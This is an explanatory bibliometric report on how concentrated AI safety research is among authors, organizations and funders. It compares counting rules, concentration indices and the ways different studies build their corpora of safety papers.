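# How Concentrated Is AI Safety Research? Measuring the Shares of Authors, Organizations and Funders

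## What is counted, and how concentration is calculated

AI safety research is meant to prevent harm from AI systems. The harms range from faulty or biased outputs of products already on the market to the loss of human control over much more capable systems, and researchers disagree about how much of that range counts as AI safety. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), an early attempt to measure the field, split it into technical work, AI ethics and AI policy. Its technical category covers specifying what a system is for, making it robust to disturbances, and monitoring and controlling it while it runs.

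The tools for measuring a research field come from bibliometrics, the counting of publications and the citations they receive. A bibliometric study of concentration needs a set of papers (its corpus), a rule for crediting each paper to people or organizations, and a formula that turns the totals into a single number. Such a study can miss work that isn't formally published. Juric and colleagues warned that a considerable amount of AI safety work appears as preprints or blog posts and never reaches a peer-reviewed outlet, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, had decided to keep most of its work unpublished for security reasons.

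### The organizations in the field

Four kinds of organization produce most of what the studies count. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, here mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Universities host research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Independent nonprofits include FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and METR, which evaluates models. Governments have begun to run their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew on all four kinds when it assembled a corpus from a list of 35 labs and some individual authors.

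Fellowship programs are the fifth kind and the hardest to classify. They pair people new to the field with established researchers for a few months. MATS, a prominent program, supported about 80 fellows and 40 mentors in its Winter 2025 cohort. A fellow's paper may list the program, the mentor's employer and the fellow's university, so it matters a good deal which of them gets the credit.

### Why anyone minds

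One worry about concentration is that a field comes to depend on a few people's judgments of quality. If a small circle decides who gets a job, a mentor or a grant, its mistakes are hard to correct, because the people best placed to object need its approval. In the Winter 2025 cohort of MATS, for example, a few people shifted the topics that some 80 newcomers would work on, perhaps for the better. Eighty-seven prospective mentors applied, asking for 223 fellows in total. An advisory board, new that year, helped select the mentors through what the program calls a "chain of trust", and the program deliberately cut the proportion of interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) in favor of evaluations, oversight and control.

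Other critics are more concerned with who employs the judges than with how few there are. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They argue that companies have commercial reasons not to study harms from their own products, and that only the companies hold the usage data outsiders would need to study those harms. In their sample, only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. This is better evidence that both groups neglect these topics than that corporate dominance causes the neglect.

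One argument for concentration is that expertise works better in one place. In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, a founding paper in the sociology of science, Robert Merton (1968) argued that a body of ideas becomes structured sooner when one person or group holds most of it than when it is spread thinly among many. His example was Freud, who focused psychologists' attention on ideas that various others had also had. Merton added that scientists cannot read everything, so they use an author's reputation to help decide what deserves their time. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman went further, according to the textbook chapter *The social structure of science*. She considered stratification essential to the advance of knowledge and thought that distributing resources equally or randomly would make the system work worse.

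Both arguments assume that reputation tracks quality. Zuckerman granted that the system fails when rewards follow criteria unrelated to performance, and Merton warned that reputation could become an "idol of authority". He described a British Association committee that rejected a manuscript that was missing Lord Rayleigh's name, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. The dispute over AI safety is therefore largely about whether its leading organizations and funders judge well. An index of concentration can show how much depends on their judgment, but it cannot measure how good that judgment is.

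### Crediting a paper to organizations

A paper might have four authors: two at a frontier lab, one at a university who led the project, and one at a nonprofit.

Whole counting, which bibliometricians usually call "full counting", credits each organization on a paper with one full paper, so a paper from a lab, a university and a nonprofit is counted three times. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes a common criticism of this method, which is that the organizations' totals add up to more than the number of papers. Anyone who computes shares from whole counts therefore needs to state the denominator.

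Fractional counting divides the paper in proportion to its authors, giving 0.5 to the lab and 0.25 each to the university and the nonprofit. Strauss and colleagues use this method for both papers and citations, and explain it with the example of a four-author paper with two authors from OpenAI. If the paper has 100 citations, the lab gets 50. Fractional counting reduced their totals of papers and citations by around two-fifths, because many of the authors worked at institutions outside their list.

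Primary attribution gives the whole paper to the organization judged to have led it, here the university, and nothing to the others. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a survey of papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences, uses this method. The survey searched the text of each safety paper for names on a curated list of organizations, then used a language model to check every hit and pick the organization presumed to have led. A company counts as primary only if its own authors lead, but a fellowship program can get the credit even if it is named only in the acknowledgments.

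Some studies record only a yes or no for each paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) marks a reference as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of the authors work at one. Exactly half of the authors in our example work at such a company, so the paper counts as non-industry unless the company published it.

| Rule | Lab | University | Nonprofit | Total |
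|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional counting | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Primary attribution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Whole counting measures participation, while fractional counting comes closer to measuring contribution, a distinction that *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* also draws. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012) prefers fractional counts for comparing universities because a whole count includes each joint paper several times, and joint papers also tend to attract more citations, so organizations that collaborate a lot gain twice. This objection to whole counting applies strongly in AI safety, where lab employees often mentor or co-author work led elsewhere. In the conference survey, Google DeepMind has 42 papers by primary attribution and 107 if any affiliation is enough.

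Fractional counting gives equal credit to the person who designed the study and the person who ran one experiment. It also needs a rule for authors with two employers. Strauss and colleagues allow one affiliation per author and, where they can, choose an institution from their own list, which favors the institutions under study. Primary attribution avoids these problems but requires a judgment about who led the work, and that judgment can be biased. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that its classifier was too lenient in naming non-corporate organizations as leaders, so Mila, a Montreal institute, was credited with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored.

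Choosing a counting method is an old problem in bibliometrics. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) cites a check of 99 bibliometric studies, which found that the choice could affect the results of two thirds of them. Many studies give no explicit reason for their choice, and *Validation of counting methods in bibliometrics* (2020) notes that there is no common standard even for describing a counting method.

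### Three measures of concentration

After credit is assigned, each of the n organizations has a total. We number the organizations from the largest total to the smallest. Organization i has total xᵢ and share sᵢ = xᵢ / X, where X is the sum of all the totals.

The top-k share is the part held by the k largest:

Top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

It is easy to grasp, but it carries no information about how the rest divides. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, chose the Gini coefficient as their main measure for that reason, and kept top shares as a check. The Gini coefficient compares every organization with every other:

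Gini = (sum of the differences |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs) / (nX)

with each pair taken once. It is 0 when all totals are equal and approaches 1 when one organization among many has everything.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which American antitrust authorities apply to the firms in a market, is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the shares makes the index depend mostly on the largest holders. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 1/n for n equal holders, so its inverse is the number of equal-sized organizations that would produce the same value.

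Suppose eight organizations publish 40, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5 papers, 100 in all. The top three publish 70% of them. The squared shares are 0.16, 0.04, 0.01 (two organizations) and 0.0025 (four organizations), which add up to an HHI of 0.23. A field split equally among a little over four organizations would have the same HHI. For the Gini coefficient, the differences in paper counts across all 28 pairs of organizations add up to 340. Dividing by the number of organizations times the number of papers, 8 × 100, gives 0.425.

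Then 92 newcomers publish one paper each, while the original eight publish as many as before, bringing the total to 192. The top-three share drops to 36% and HHI to about 0.065, the value for some fifteen equal organizations, so the field is less concentrated by both measures. But the sum of the pairwise differences rises to 8,804, and dividing it by 100 × 192 gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.46, slightly more unequal than before.

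These results are consistent because HHI and the top-k share measure how much of the total the big organizations hold, so every paper by an outsider lowers them. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the organizations are, so it is high when there are many very small ones and a few large ones. HHI also shows this inequality when it is compared with its minimum, the value it would have if all the organizations were equal. For eight organizations the minimum is 0.125 and the actual HHI is 1.8 times that, while for a hundred the minimum is 0.01 and the actual HHI is about 6.5 times that.

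The number of papers each new organization has matters, as well as the number of new organizations. The table adds two variants in which eight more organizations join, with ten papers each in one variant and none in the other.

| Organizations | Top-3 share | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original eight | 70% | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Plus 92 with one paper each | 36% | 0.065 | 0.46 |
| Plus 8 with ten papers each | 39% | 0.096 | 0.28 |
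| Plus 8 with no papers | 70% | 0.23 | 0.71 |

Adding new organizations with a middling number of papers lowers the HHI, the top-three share and the Gini coefficient. Adding organizations with no papers doesn't change the HHI or the top-three share, but it sharply raises the Gini coefficient, even though the research itself is the same. This matters for AI safety because much of the recent growth at conferences comes from outside the established organizations, and a study that tracks only a fixed list of known names will miss most of those newcomers.

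Measures of citation inequality also depend on whether uncited articles are included. Kozlowski and colleagues studied articles from 1980 to 2020 in Web of Science, a large index of journals. When they counted the citations that each year's articles later received, the Gini coefficient was between 0.45 and 0.60 without uncited articles and between 0.60 and 0.70 with them. When they instead counted the citations that each year's articles made, inequality rose by 4 to 7% over the period without uncited articles but fell by 5 to 8% with them.

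HHI has the opposite weakness. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, describe it as highly sensitive to the number of competing units, and they attribute its long decline in their data simply to the exponential growth in papers published and cited. *The Memory of Science* (2016) prefers the Gini coefficient because HHI depends on sample size. HHI or a top-k share is more useful for judging whether a few organizations could steer the field, while the Gini coefficient is needed to measure how unequal its members are. Any of these figures is hard to interpret without the number of organizations and the rule for including them.

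Measured concentration can also depend on the unit chosen. All three formulas work on organizations, authors, papers, grants or whole disciplines. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026), for instance, uses HHI to measure how much citations cluster in a few fields. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that concentration among articles does not necessarily mirror concentration among authors, because some authors write far more than others and co-authorship habits change.

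### Cumulative advantage

A common explanation for such inequality is cumulative advantage, in which people who are already recognized gain further recognition and resources more easily. Merton drew the idea from Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly told her that well-known scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little, especially when the two write a paper together or make the same discovery independently. He named this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which whoever has receives more and whoever has not loses even what he has.

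Merton saw the same principle among institutions. Centers with a record of excellence receive far more resources, and their prestige attracts a disproportionate share of promising students. He reported that six American universities had produced 22% of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of the PhDs who later won a Nobel prize.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave the idea a mathematical form in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), which begins with a game. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and a player draws one at random. If it is red, the draw counts as a success, and the player puts the ball back, adds another red one and draws again. If it is black, the game ends for that urn. The chance of success is 1/2 at first, then 2/3, then 3/4, and after n successes it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With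 N urns, the expected number that reach at least n successes is N/(n + 1). On average, half the urns have no successes, and one in a hundred has 99 or more.

Price adapted the game to citations by making it a continuous process. New papers keep arriving, and each new citation goes to an existing paper with a probability proportional to the citations it already has. Publication counts as a paper's first citation, because otherwise no paper could start gaining them. In the long run, the share of papers with n citations settles into a fixed distribution that falls off as a power of n for large n. Price expected a power of about 3 for an index covering one year of citations, and a count of about 1.9 million papers in the 1967 index gave 3.2. The same mathematics yields Lotka's law, an older regularity in how many papers authors write. Price's model keeps only half of Merton's verse, since papers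 benefit from the citations they already have but aren't penalized for attracting none.

A skewed distribution of papers or citations does not prove that cumulative advantage produced it, as a variation on Price's own game shows. Suppose the urns are replaced by players who each have a fixed chance p of success, with the values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1. Past success no longer helps anyone. The expected proportion of players with at least n successes is then the average of pⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1), the same as with the urns. Someone who watched every draw could not tell the two games apart, because a run of successes is equally good evidence of a growing advantage and of a talent that was there from the start.

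Price saw that feedback alone could not explain how any paper becomes famous. At the rate the literature was growing in his day, a paper would need about 14 citations before it could expect one more per year, which is far too slow. He concluded that peers judge a paper soon after it appears and give it an initial burst of citations. He took this burst as a measure of "quality" and thought that in most cases it probably determines how the paper is cited later. Feedback may not fully explain Merton's figures on the six universities either. Those universities may have made their students better scientists, given them better connections, or admitted the ones who would have succeeded anywhere.

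Totals alone cannot separate these explanations. DiPrete and Eirich, who reviewed the sociological literature, define cumulative advantage as a process over time in which a favorable position becomes a resource for further gains, and they found that authors use the term in several senses. Evidence for it has to show that position produces further gains when merit is held constant. Merton proposed testing this by finding discoveries that scientists of very unequal rank made independently and checking whether the better-known scientist's work is cited sooner and more widely.

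## Deciding which papers are AI safety papers

AI safety has no agreed list of papers, so researchers have to build one for each study before they can credit papers to organizations. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that the field has no authoritative journal and that the leading research repositories have no single category for it. Some researchers search databases for particular words, and others train a classifier, ask a language model to sort abstracts, or collect the publications of a list of known labs. Frontier labs dominate some of the resulting lists of papers and barely appear in others.

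### Searching for words

Juric and colleagues searched by keyword in January 2020 for work published between 1985 and 2019, with separate queries for topics such as value alignment, reward hacking and AI policy. They adjusted the queries in Scopus, a large database of academic literature, until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, then reused the queries in Web of Science and Google Scholar. They give no total, but "machine learning" appears 3,052 times among the documents' keywords, so the corpus contains thousands of papers.

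The 90% figure measures how much of what they retrieved was relevant, not how much relevant work they missed. Their query for value alignment, for example, required "artificial" and "ethics" as well as either "value alignment" or "alignment problem", and a technical paper on training a model from human feedback may well lack that combination. They left out verifiability because they couldn't find a query that gave clean results.

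Other queries were very broad. Any paper with the phrase "adversarial examples" (inputs designed to make a model fail) qualified, as did any that combined "explainable" with "machine learning". The technical journals with the most papers were *Expert Systems with Applications* (249), *IEEE Access* (237) and *Neurocomputing* (200), and common keywords included fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms. Much of this work is applied computer science with little connection to frontier models, so frontier labs would probably account for a tiny share of it.

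Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched much more narrowly. They searched Scopus for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords, and found 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025. The University of Louisville and the University of Oxford come first with 25 documents each. Google and DeepMind have seven each, and OpenAI and Anthropic have fewer than seven, the minimum for appearing in the table. Roman Yampolskiy, who works at Louisville, also has 25 documents, so he alone seems to account for its position. The table also lists Louisville's engineering school separately, with 16.

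The labs are nearly absent because the search selects papers by their wording. A paper about the field as a whole has to use the phrase "AI safety", but one that identifies concepts inside a language model or finds a way around its safeguards doesn't need to. Only 17 of the 608 documents from the whole period are from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The conference survey described earlier found 370 safety papers at NeurIPS and two similar conferences in 2024 alone. Gaps in Scopus may explain part of the difference, but a search for two phrases would miss many of these papers even in a complete database.

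The country figures in the same study also depend on the counting rule. Azmi and colleagues credit the United States with 37% of the documents, the United Kingdom with 19% and Germany with 9%, and conclude that the three produced over 65%. These are whole counts, and the top twenty countries have 716 documents between them, more than the 608 in the corpus. The combined share of the three is therefore probably lower than 65%.

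### Training a classifier

Selecting papers by their citations can include work that doesn't use any particular phrase. CSET grouped publications into clusters by their citation links, then looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (methods by which a model learns what its objective should be). This approach covers only the areas that someone has thought to look for, and CSET said that its three were not exhaustive. It also works better for established topics than for new ones, which have had little time to build up citations.

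ETO now uses a trained classifier to identify AI safety papers. ETO starts from a database of over 280 million scholarly articles, including preprints, and keeps those on AI that have an English title or abstract. It defines safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. The definition covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and monitoring and control. It excludes research agendas and studies of the field itself. Policy papers and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify.

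These boundaries favor universities and industrial companies that work on explainable or unbiased machine learning over nonprofits that produce agendas, policy analysis or conceptual arguments. The ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's current Research Almanac include Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

To build the classifier, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. Other researchers independently applied the same definition to 256 of them and agreed 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 simple rules, mostly based on keywords, venues and dates, for guessing whether an article was about safety. They combined these guesses into rough labels for a larger set of articles, including 15,000 that nobody had marked, and trained a model on those labels. ETO's *Documentation*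 reports that, in a test, 73% of the articles the model flagged were relevant and the model found 80% of the relevant articles.

The classifier's precision in actual use could be well below 73%. The published scores imply that about three in ten articles in the test set were safety articles, whereas ETO estimates that safety makes up only about 2% of AI research. With more irrelevant articles to sort, the model has more chances to flag one by mistake. Outsiders can partly check this because CSET has released the classifier's predictions for English-language works in OpenAlex, a large open index.

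### Did the American share really fall?

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that 30% of safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had at least one author at an American organization, as did 44% of the most-cited tenth of each year's articles. For these shares, the previous edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, gave 40% and 58%, and the current Almanac gives 21% and 30%.

| Years covered | Safety articles | US, all | US, top-cited tenth | China, all | China, top-cited tenth |
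|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 58% | 12% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 44% | 12% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied by the shares) | 21% | 30% | 12% | 16% |

The first and last of these periods overlap in four of their six years, so the American share could have halved only if it had collapsed in the other years. The article counts show that the data changed too. Thirty percent of 45,000 is about 13,500 American articles for 2018–2023, but the Almanac now has only 11,829 for 2019–2024. The two periods differ only in that 2024 replaces 2018, so if the records for 2019–2023 had stayed the same, American organizations would have published about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018.

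That can't be right, because the Almanac also reports that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. If growth was steady, there were about 1,500 American articles in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024. The 2018 figure would then have to be around 4,200, almost three times the 2019 figure.

ETO had changed its data. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new system for matching authors to organizations and countries. The system added more than 3.5 million country affiliations but also corrected existing ones, so some publication counts went down. ETO also dropped Web of Science as a source and lost about 7% of its publications, though it found the loss fairly even across regions and fields. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says the current edition builds on the improved affiliations.

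The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, also looks too steep. The second edition has about 15,000 more articles than the first, but only about 1,500 of them are American. If the older records had not changed, the American share would have dropped to a fifth or less in 2023, after averaging 40% over the previous six years. ETO described the change among top-cited articles as a couple of percentage points relative to European authors, although the American figure had fallen by 14 points. It added that its numbers were "fuzzy estimates" and that the difference might not be meaningful.

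Part of the decline is nevertheless real. In the current edition, which uses one version of the data throughout, American output grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024, while China's grew by 365% and India's by 1,481%. Output grew faster in all nine other leading countries than in the United States. The data don't show how much of the drop from 40% to 21% this explains.

Two of ETO's rules also affect these shares. According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article with no known affiliation stays in the total but counts for no country, which lowers every country's share. The Almanac leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, which probably lowers China's share most.

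In all three editions, the American share of top-cited articles is between 1.4 and 1.5 times the American share of all articles, a ratio that has been more stable than either share. China's share of top-cited articles is also higher than its share of all articles, by a ratio of about 1.7 in the first edition and 1.3 in the latest. Whole counting, which favors those who collaborate a lot, may raise the ratio for both countries.

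Rankings of organizations have shifted as well. In the 2018–2023 edition, Tsinghua University was fifth and was the only institution in the top ten outside the United States. In the current edition, it is second, the Chinese Academy of Sciences is third and the Technical University of Munich is ninth. New articles will explain some of this change, but corrected affiliations could easily explain some too.

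### Asking a language model to read the abstracts

The conference survey used a general-purpose language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, instead of training a classifier. It started with all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. The model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety (risks from frontier models and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

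| Conference year | Safety share | Papers judged safety, out of all accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The safety share grew about 25-fold, rising most steeply between 2023 and 2024, but ETO put safety at about 2% of AI research in both of its first two editions. The results probably differ mainly because the survey and ETO define safety differently. The survey puts much of what ETO counts as safety, such as explainability and bias, in other classes. Its definition also centers on frontier models, so it was bound to find few papers in 2019, when far fewer researchers were working on large language models. The 25-fold rise describes one kind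 of safety research at three conferences, and most of the rise came after the period that ETO's first two editions covered.

The survey includes the instructions given to the model and the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can check individual decisions. It gives no overall error rate, but the model flagged only 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as AI safety papers, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than a third of a percent of that year's papers. Recent years are harder to judge because many more papers now deal with language models and are borderline cases.

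For measuring concentration, the main advantage of this design is that it selects papers regardless of who wrote them. The survey looked for organizations only after choosing the papers, and about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers it could check had a verified link to an organization or funder on its list. A corpus limited to papers with such a link would have missed about three quarters of those 2,300.

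### Starting from a list of labs

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* gathered its 1,780 safety papers partly in this way. The paper notes that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. It started with an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers, then added papers and preprints, up to July 9, 2025, from 35 labs and from individual researchers named in earlier surveys. The labs include Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Research and Meta, as well as nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR.

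This was a reasonable way to compare the topics of AI safety with those of AI ethics, which was the purpose of the study. It would be a poor way to measure how much of the field the labs produce, because searching Anthropic's website for papers without also searching universities' websites would inflate Anthropic's share.

The size of the bias depends on how much of each group's work the corpus captures. Suppose that labs wrote L safety papers and everyone else wrote O, and that the corpus contains a fraction a of the labs' papers and a fraction b of the others. The labs' measured share is then

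aL / (aL + bO)

If a and b are equal, the measured share is correct even when both are small. If they differ, the measured ratio of lab papers to other papers is wrong by a factor of a/b. For example, if labs wrote 300 of a field's 1,000 papers, a list-based corpus with all of the labs' papers (a = 1) and 40% of the rest (b = 0.4) would contain 300 lab papers and 280 others. Labs would appear to have written 52% of the field's papers instead of 30%. The peer-reviewed collection in *Bridging the Gap* reduces this bias by raising b, but nobody has measured by how much.

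Lists can also inflate the labs' share by bringing in papers that have little to do with safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* names continual learning and self-supervised learning, both general machine-learning topics, among the methods that appear in its safety papers but not in its ethics papers. The study applied inclusion criteria, but these examples suggest that some papers with only a loose connection to safety got in. Several of the listed organizations, such as Meta and Google Research, publish a great deal of general machine learning.

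A list also tends to preserve reputations from the time it was made. The authors took their labs from earlier surveys, so an organization that those surveys overlooked can enter only through the peer-reviewed collection, a listed individual or a co-author at a listed lab. This creates a version of the Matthew effect in the measurement, since organizations that were already known get counted more fully.

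### What the missing venues do to the shares

Conference corpora, by contrast, can undercount labs' work. An academic's career depends heavily on peer-reviewed papers, while a frontier lab can publish findings on its own website and still reach many readers. If conferences had accepted 30% of the labs' papers in the imaginary field and 80% of everyone else's, the corpus would contain 90 lab papers and 560 others, and the labs' share would be 14%. The labs' measured share of the same field can thus be 14% or 52%, depending on where the papers come from.

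Nobody knows the real values of a and b, but the direction of the bias is often clear from who uses each kind of outlet:

- Leaving out preprints and lab web pages lowers the share of frontier labs, and of nonprofits that publish in the same way. It raises the share of universities.
- Leaving out reports lowers the share of policy and evaluation nonprofits and of government institutes. It also hides the safety documentation that labs release with new models.
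- Leaving out forum posts mainly lowers the share of nonprofits and independent researchers, and so raises that of labs and universities. *Bridging the Gap* acknowledges that its corpus may miss developments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers discuss their work.
- Leaving out workshop papers probably lowers the share of fellowship programs, whose participants have only a few months to produce something.

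Almost all of these omissions reduce nonprofits' measured share, so a conference corpus very likely understates how much of the research they do. The effect on frontier labs is less certain, because omitting the labs' own web pages lowers their share while omitting forum posts raises it. The missing web pages probably have the larger effect.

The same gap appears in the topics of conference papers. The survey found 657 papers on interpretability but only 9 on AI control (keeping a system from doing harm even if it is trying to) and 5 on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it). Yet MATS chose control as one of the areas to expand. Redwood Research has done much of the work on control and Anthropic much of the work on model organisms, so a corpus with so few papers on these topics understates both organizations' contributions.

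Such low counts could also have causes other than missing venues. The survey assigned each paper to a single topic, so the model may have classified some control papers as monitoring (53) or scalable oversight (164), and some model organisms papers as scheming and deception (34). Control and model organisms are also young areas, and peer review takes months. Mislabeled topics wouldn't change the organizations' shares, because the papers would still be in the corpus, but leaving out papers that never went to a conference could.

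Adding the missing material makes items harder to compare, because a forum post may take an afternoon and a conference paper may take a year. If each is one item in the data, a few prolific bloggers could count for more than a university department. A study could count posts and papers separately, or include only posts that later papers cite, but the second rule would again favor authors who are already well known.

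Labs, like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keep some of their safety work internal, so it never appears in any corpus. ETO says it cannot know how much hidden research exists or how including it would change its figures. The omission can only lower frontier labs' measured share of the work, unless other organizations keep an even larger part of theirs private.

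## Which organizations write the papers

The conference survey is the best available count of organizations because its safety papers were chosen without regard to who wrote them, although it covers only three conferences. Its list includes funders as well as safety organizations and fellowship programs. The researchers searched each paper's first page and the beginning of its acknowledgments for these names, and they estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations.

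### MATS or Google DeepMind?

By primary attribution, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Together they led 136 papers, about 6% of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text could be retrieved for the survey.

Google DeepMind has 107 papers with at least one affiliated author, OpenAI has 74 and Anthropic has 51. These add up to 232, or 10% of the total, but the labs' combined share is lower if some papers have authors at more than one of them. The share would be just under 5% if every OpenAI and Anthropic paper also had a Google DeepMind author, which is very unlikely. Allowing for the missed affiliations would raise the upper limit from 10% to about 11%.

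The order changes mainly because lab employees work on projects led by other organizations. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107 papers and had a secondary role in the other 65. OpenAI and Anthropic each led at most 42, since leading more would have put them in third place. OpenAI therefore had a secondary role in at least 32 of its 74 papers, and Anthropic in at least 9 of its 51.

The survey's deliberately laxer rules for non-corporate organizations also favor MATS and Mila. Only six papers separate first place from third, so the difference in rules could easily explain the order.

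It's also unclear what it means for MATS to lead a paper. Its fellows have mentors, some of whom work at labs, and a mentor may well have chosen the research question. Crediting the paper to MATS hides that influence. Counting every author's affiliation shows it if the mentor is an author, but gives a lab the same credit when its employee is listed as an author and only commented on drafts.

The shares are much higher among the roughly 600 papers with a verified link to a listed organization or funder. MATS, Mila and Google DeepMind led 23% of these, and the three labs took part in up to 39%. A few organizations are therefore prominent within the established safety community, but that community accounts for only about a quarter of the safety papers at these conferences. All papers count equally in these figures, whereas Strauss and colleagues also counted citations.

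### Newcomers, or a looser definition?

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to an organization or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 (16%) were. The survey concludes that most of the field's growth comes from researchers outside the established organizations.

Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, because classifying two of them differently would have changed the share from 56% to 33%. A better starting point is the share for all of 2019 to 2025, found by subtracting the 2026 papers from the totals. About 450 of those 1,329 safety papers had a link, or roughly a third, so the share halved in 2026. Missing texts can't explain the drop, because the survey failed to retrieve only 45 of the 2026 papers, and even if all of them had links, the share would be just under 20%.

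The drop could still be partly an artifact if, over time, the list missed more important organizations or the classifier accepted more papers that have little to do with safety. A constant error would lower the linked share in every year without producing a decline.

The list seems to leave out some major producers. In ETO's Research Almanac, which doesn't depend on a list of safety organizations, Carnegie Mellon University ranks first with 646 articles from 2019 to 2024, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Tsinghua has 145 of the roughly 5,500 top-cited articles, or 2.6%. With the same share of the conference papers, it would have about 60, more than Anthropic. The survey's method favored non-corporate organizations and still put MATS first with 48, so Tsinghua probably wasn't on its list.

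An unlinked paper can therefore come from a large, well-known university. The growth is still real, though. If Tsinghua was also missing from the list in 2019, a rise in its output since then is the kind of outside growth that the survey describes.

ETO's broader corpus is also less concentrated at the top. Its three largest organizations together wrote at most 3% of the articles, and its ten largest at most 8%. These figures count each paper in full for every organization on it, so the real shares are lower if the organizations wrote papers together.

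The survey's list could also be missing newer safety organizations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a dataset of organizations with estimates of their staff, includes 20 technical organizations that started in 2024 or 2025, and these have about 18% of the active staff. If the survey's list missed all of them and they publish as much per person as the rest, adding their papers would raise the 2026 total from 150 to about 180, or 19%, still far below a third.

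The classifier is a more serious problem. Interpretability and alignment training, which shapes a model's behavior to match what people want, make up 48% of the survey's safety papers, and both have uses outside safety. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as a safety technique but also makes models more helpful. The classifier could easily label a paper as safety research when its aim was to refine this technique for a better chatbot. As more machine learning research dealt with language models, the number of papers that could be misclassified this way grew.

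For the linked share to have stayed at a third, more than half of the 954 papers from 2026 would have to be wrongly counted as safety papers, leaving only about 450, and the earlier years would have to contain no such errors. That would be an extraordinary rate of outright mistakes, but it's less implausible that half the papers have only a loose connection to safety. The survey scored each paper on a seven-point scale for how central safety is to it, so repeating the calculation with only the highest-scoring papers would be a good test.

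Staff numbers support the idea that outsiders entered the field. The number of safety papers at the conferences rose more than sevenfold from 2023 to 2025, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical staff at safety organizations grew by 21% a year, or 46% over two years. Actual growth was probably faster, because the dataset assumes that every organization has had its present staff since it was founded, but it is very unlikely to have been sevenfold. The people already in these organizations are also unlikely to have become five times as productive.

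The most likely explanation is that many outsiders started working on safety and that some of their papers are only loosely about it. Whatever the explanation, no organization on the list can have led a large share of the 2026 papers, because all 150 linked papers together make up only 16% of that year's total.

### What the labs publish themselves

Conference papers give a partial view of the labs' research. Delaney and colleagues started from the labs' own publications, collecting papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They looked for research on how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. A paper qualified if it was on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They read through the websites by hand and searched preprint titles for particular words.

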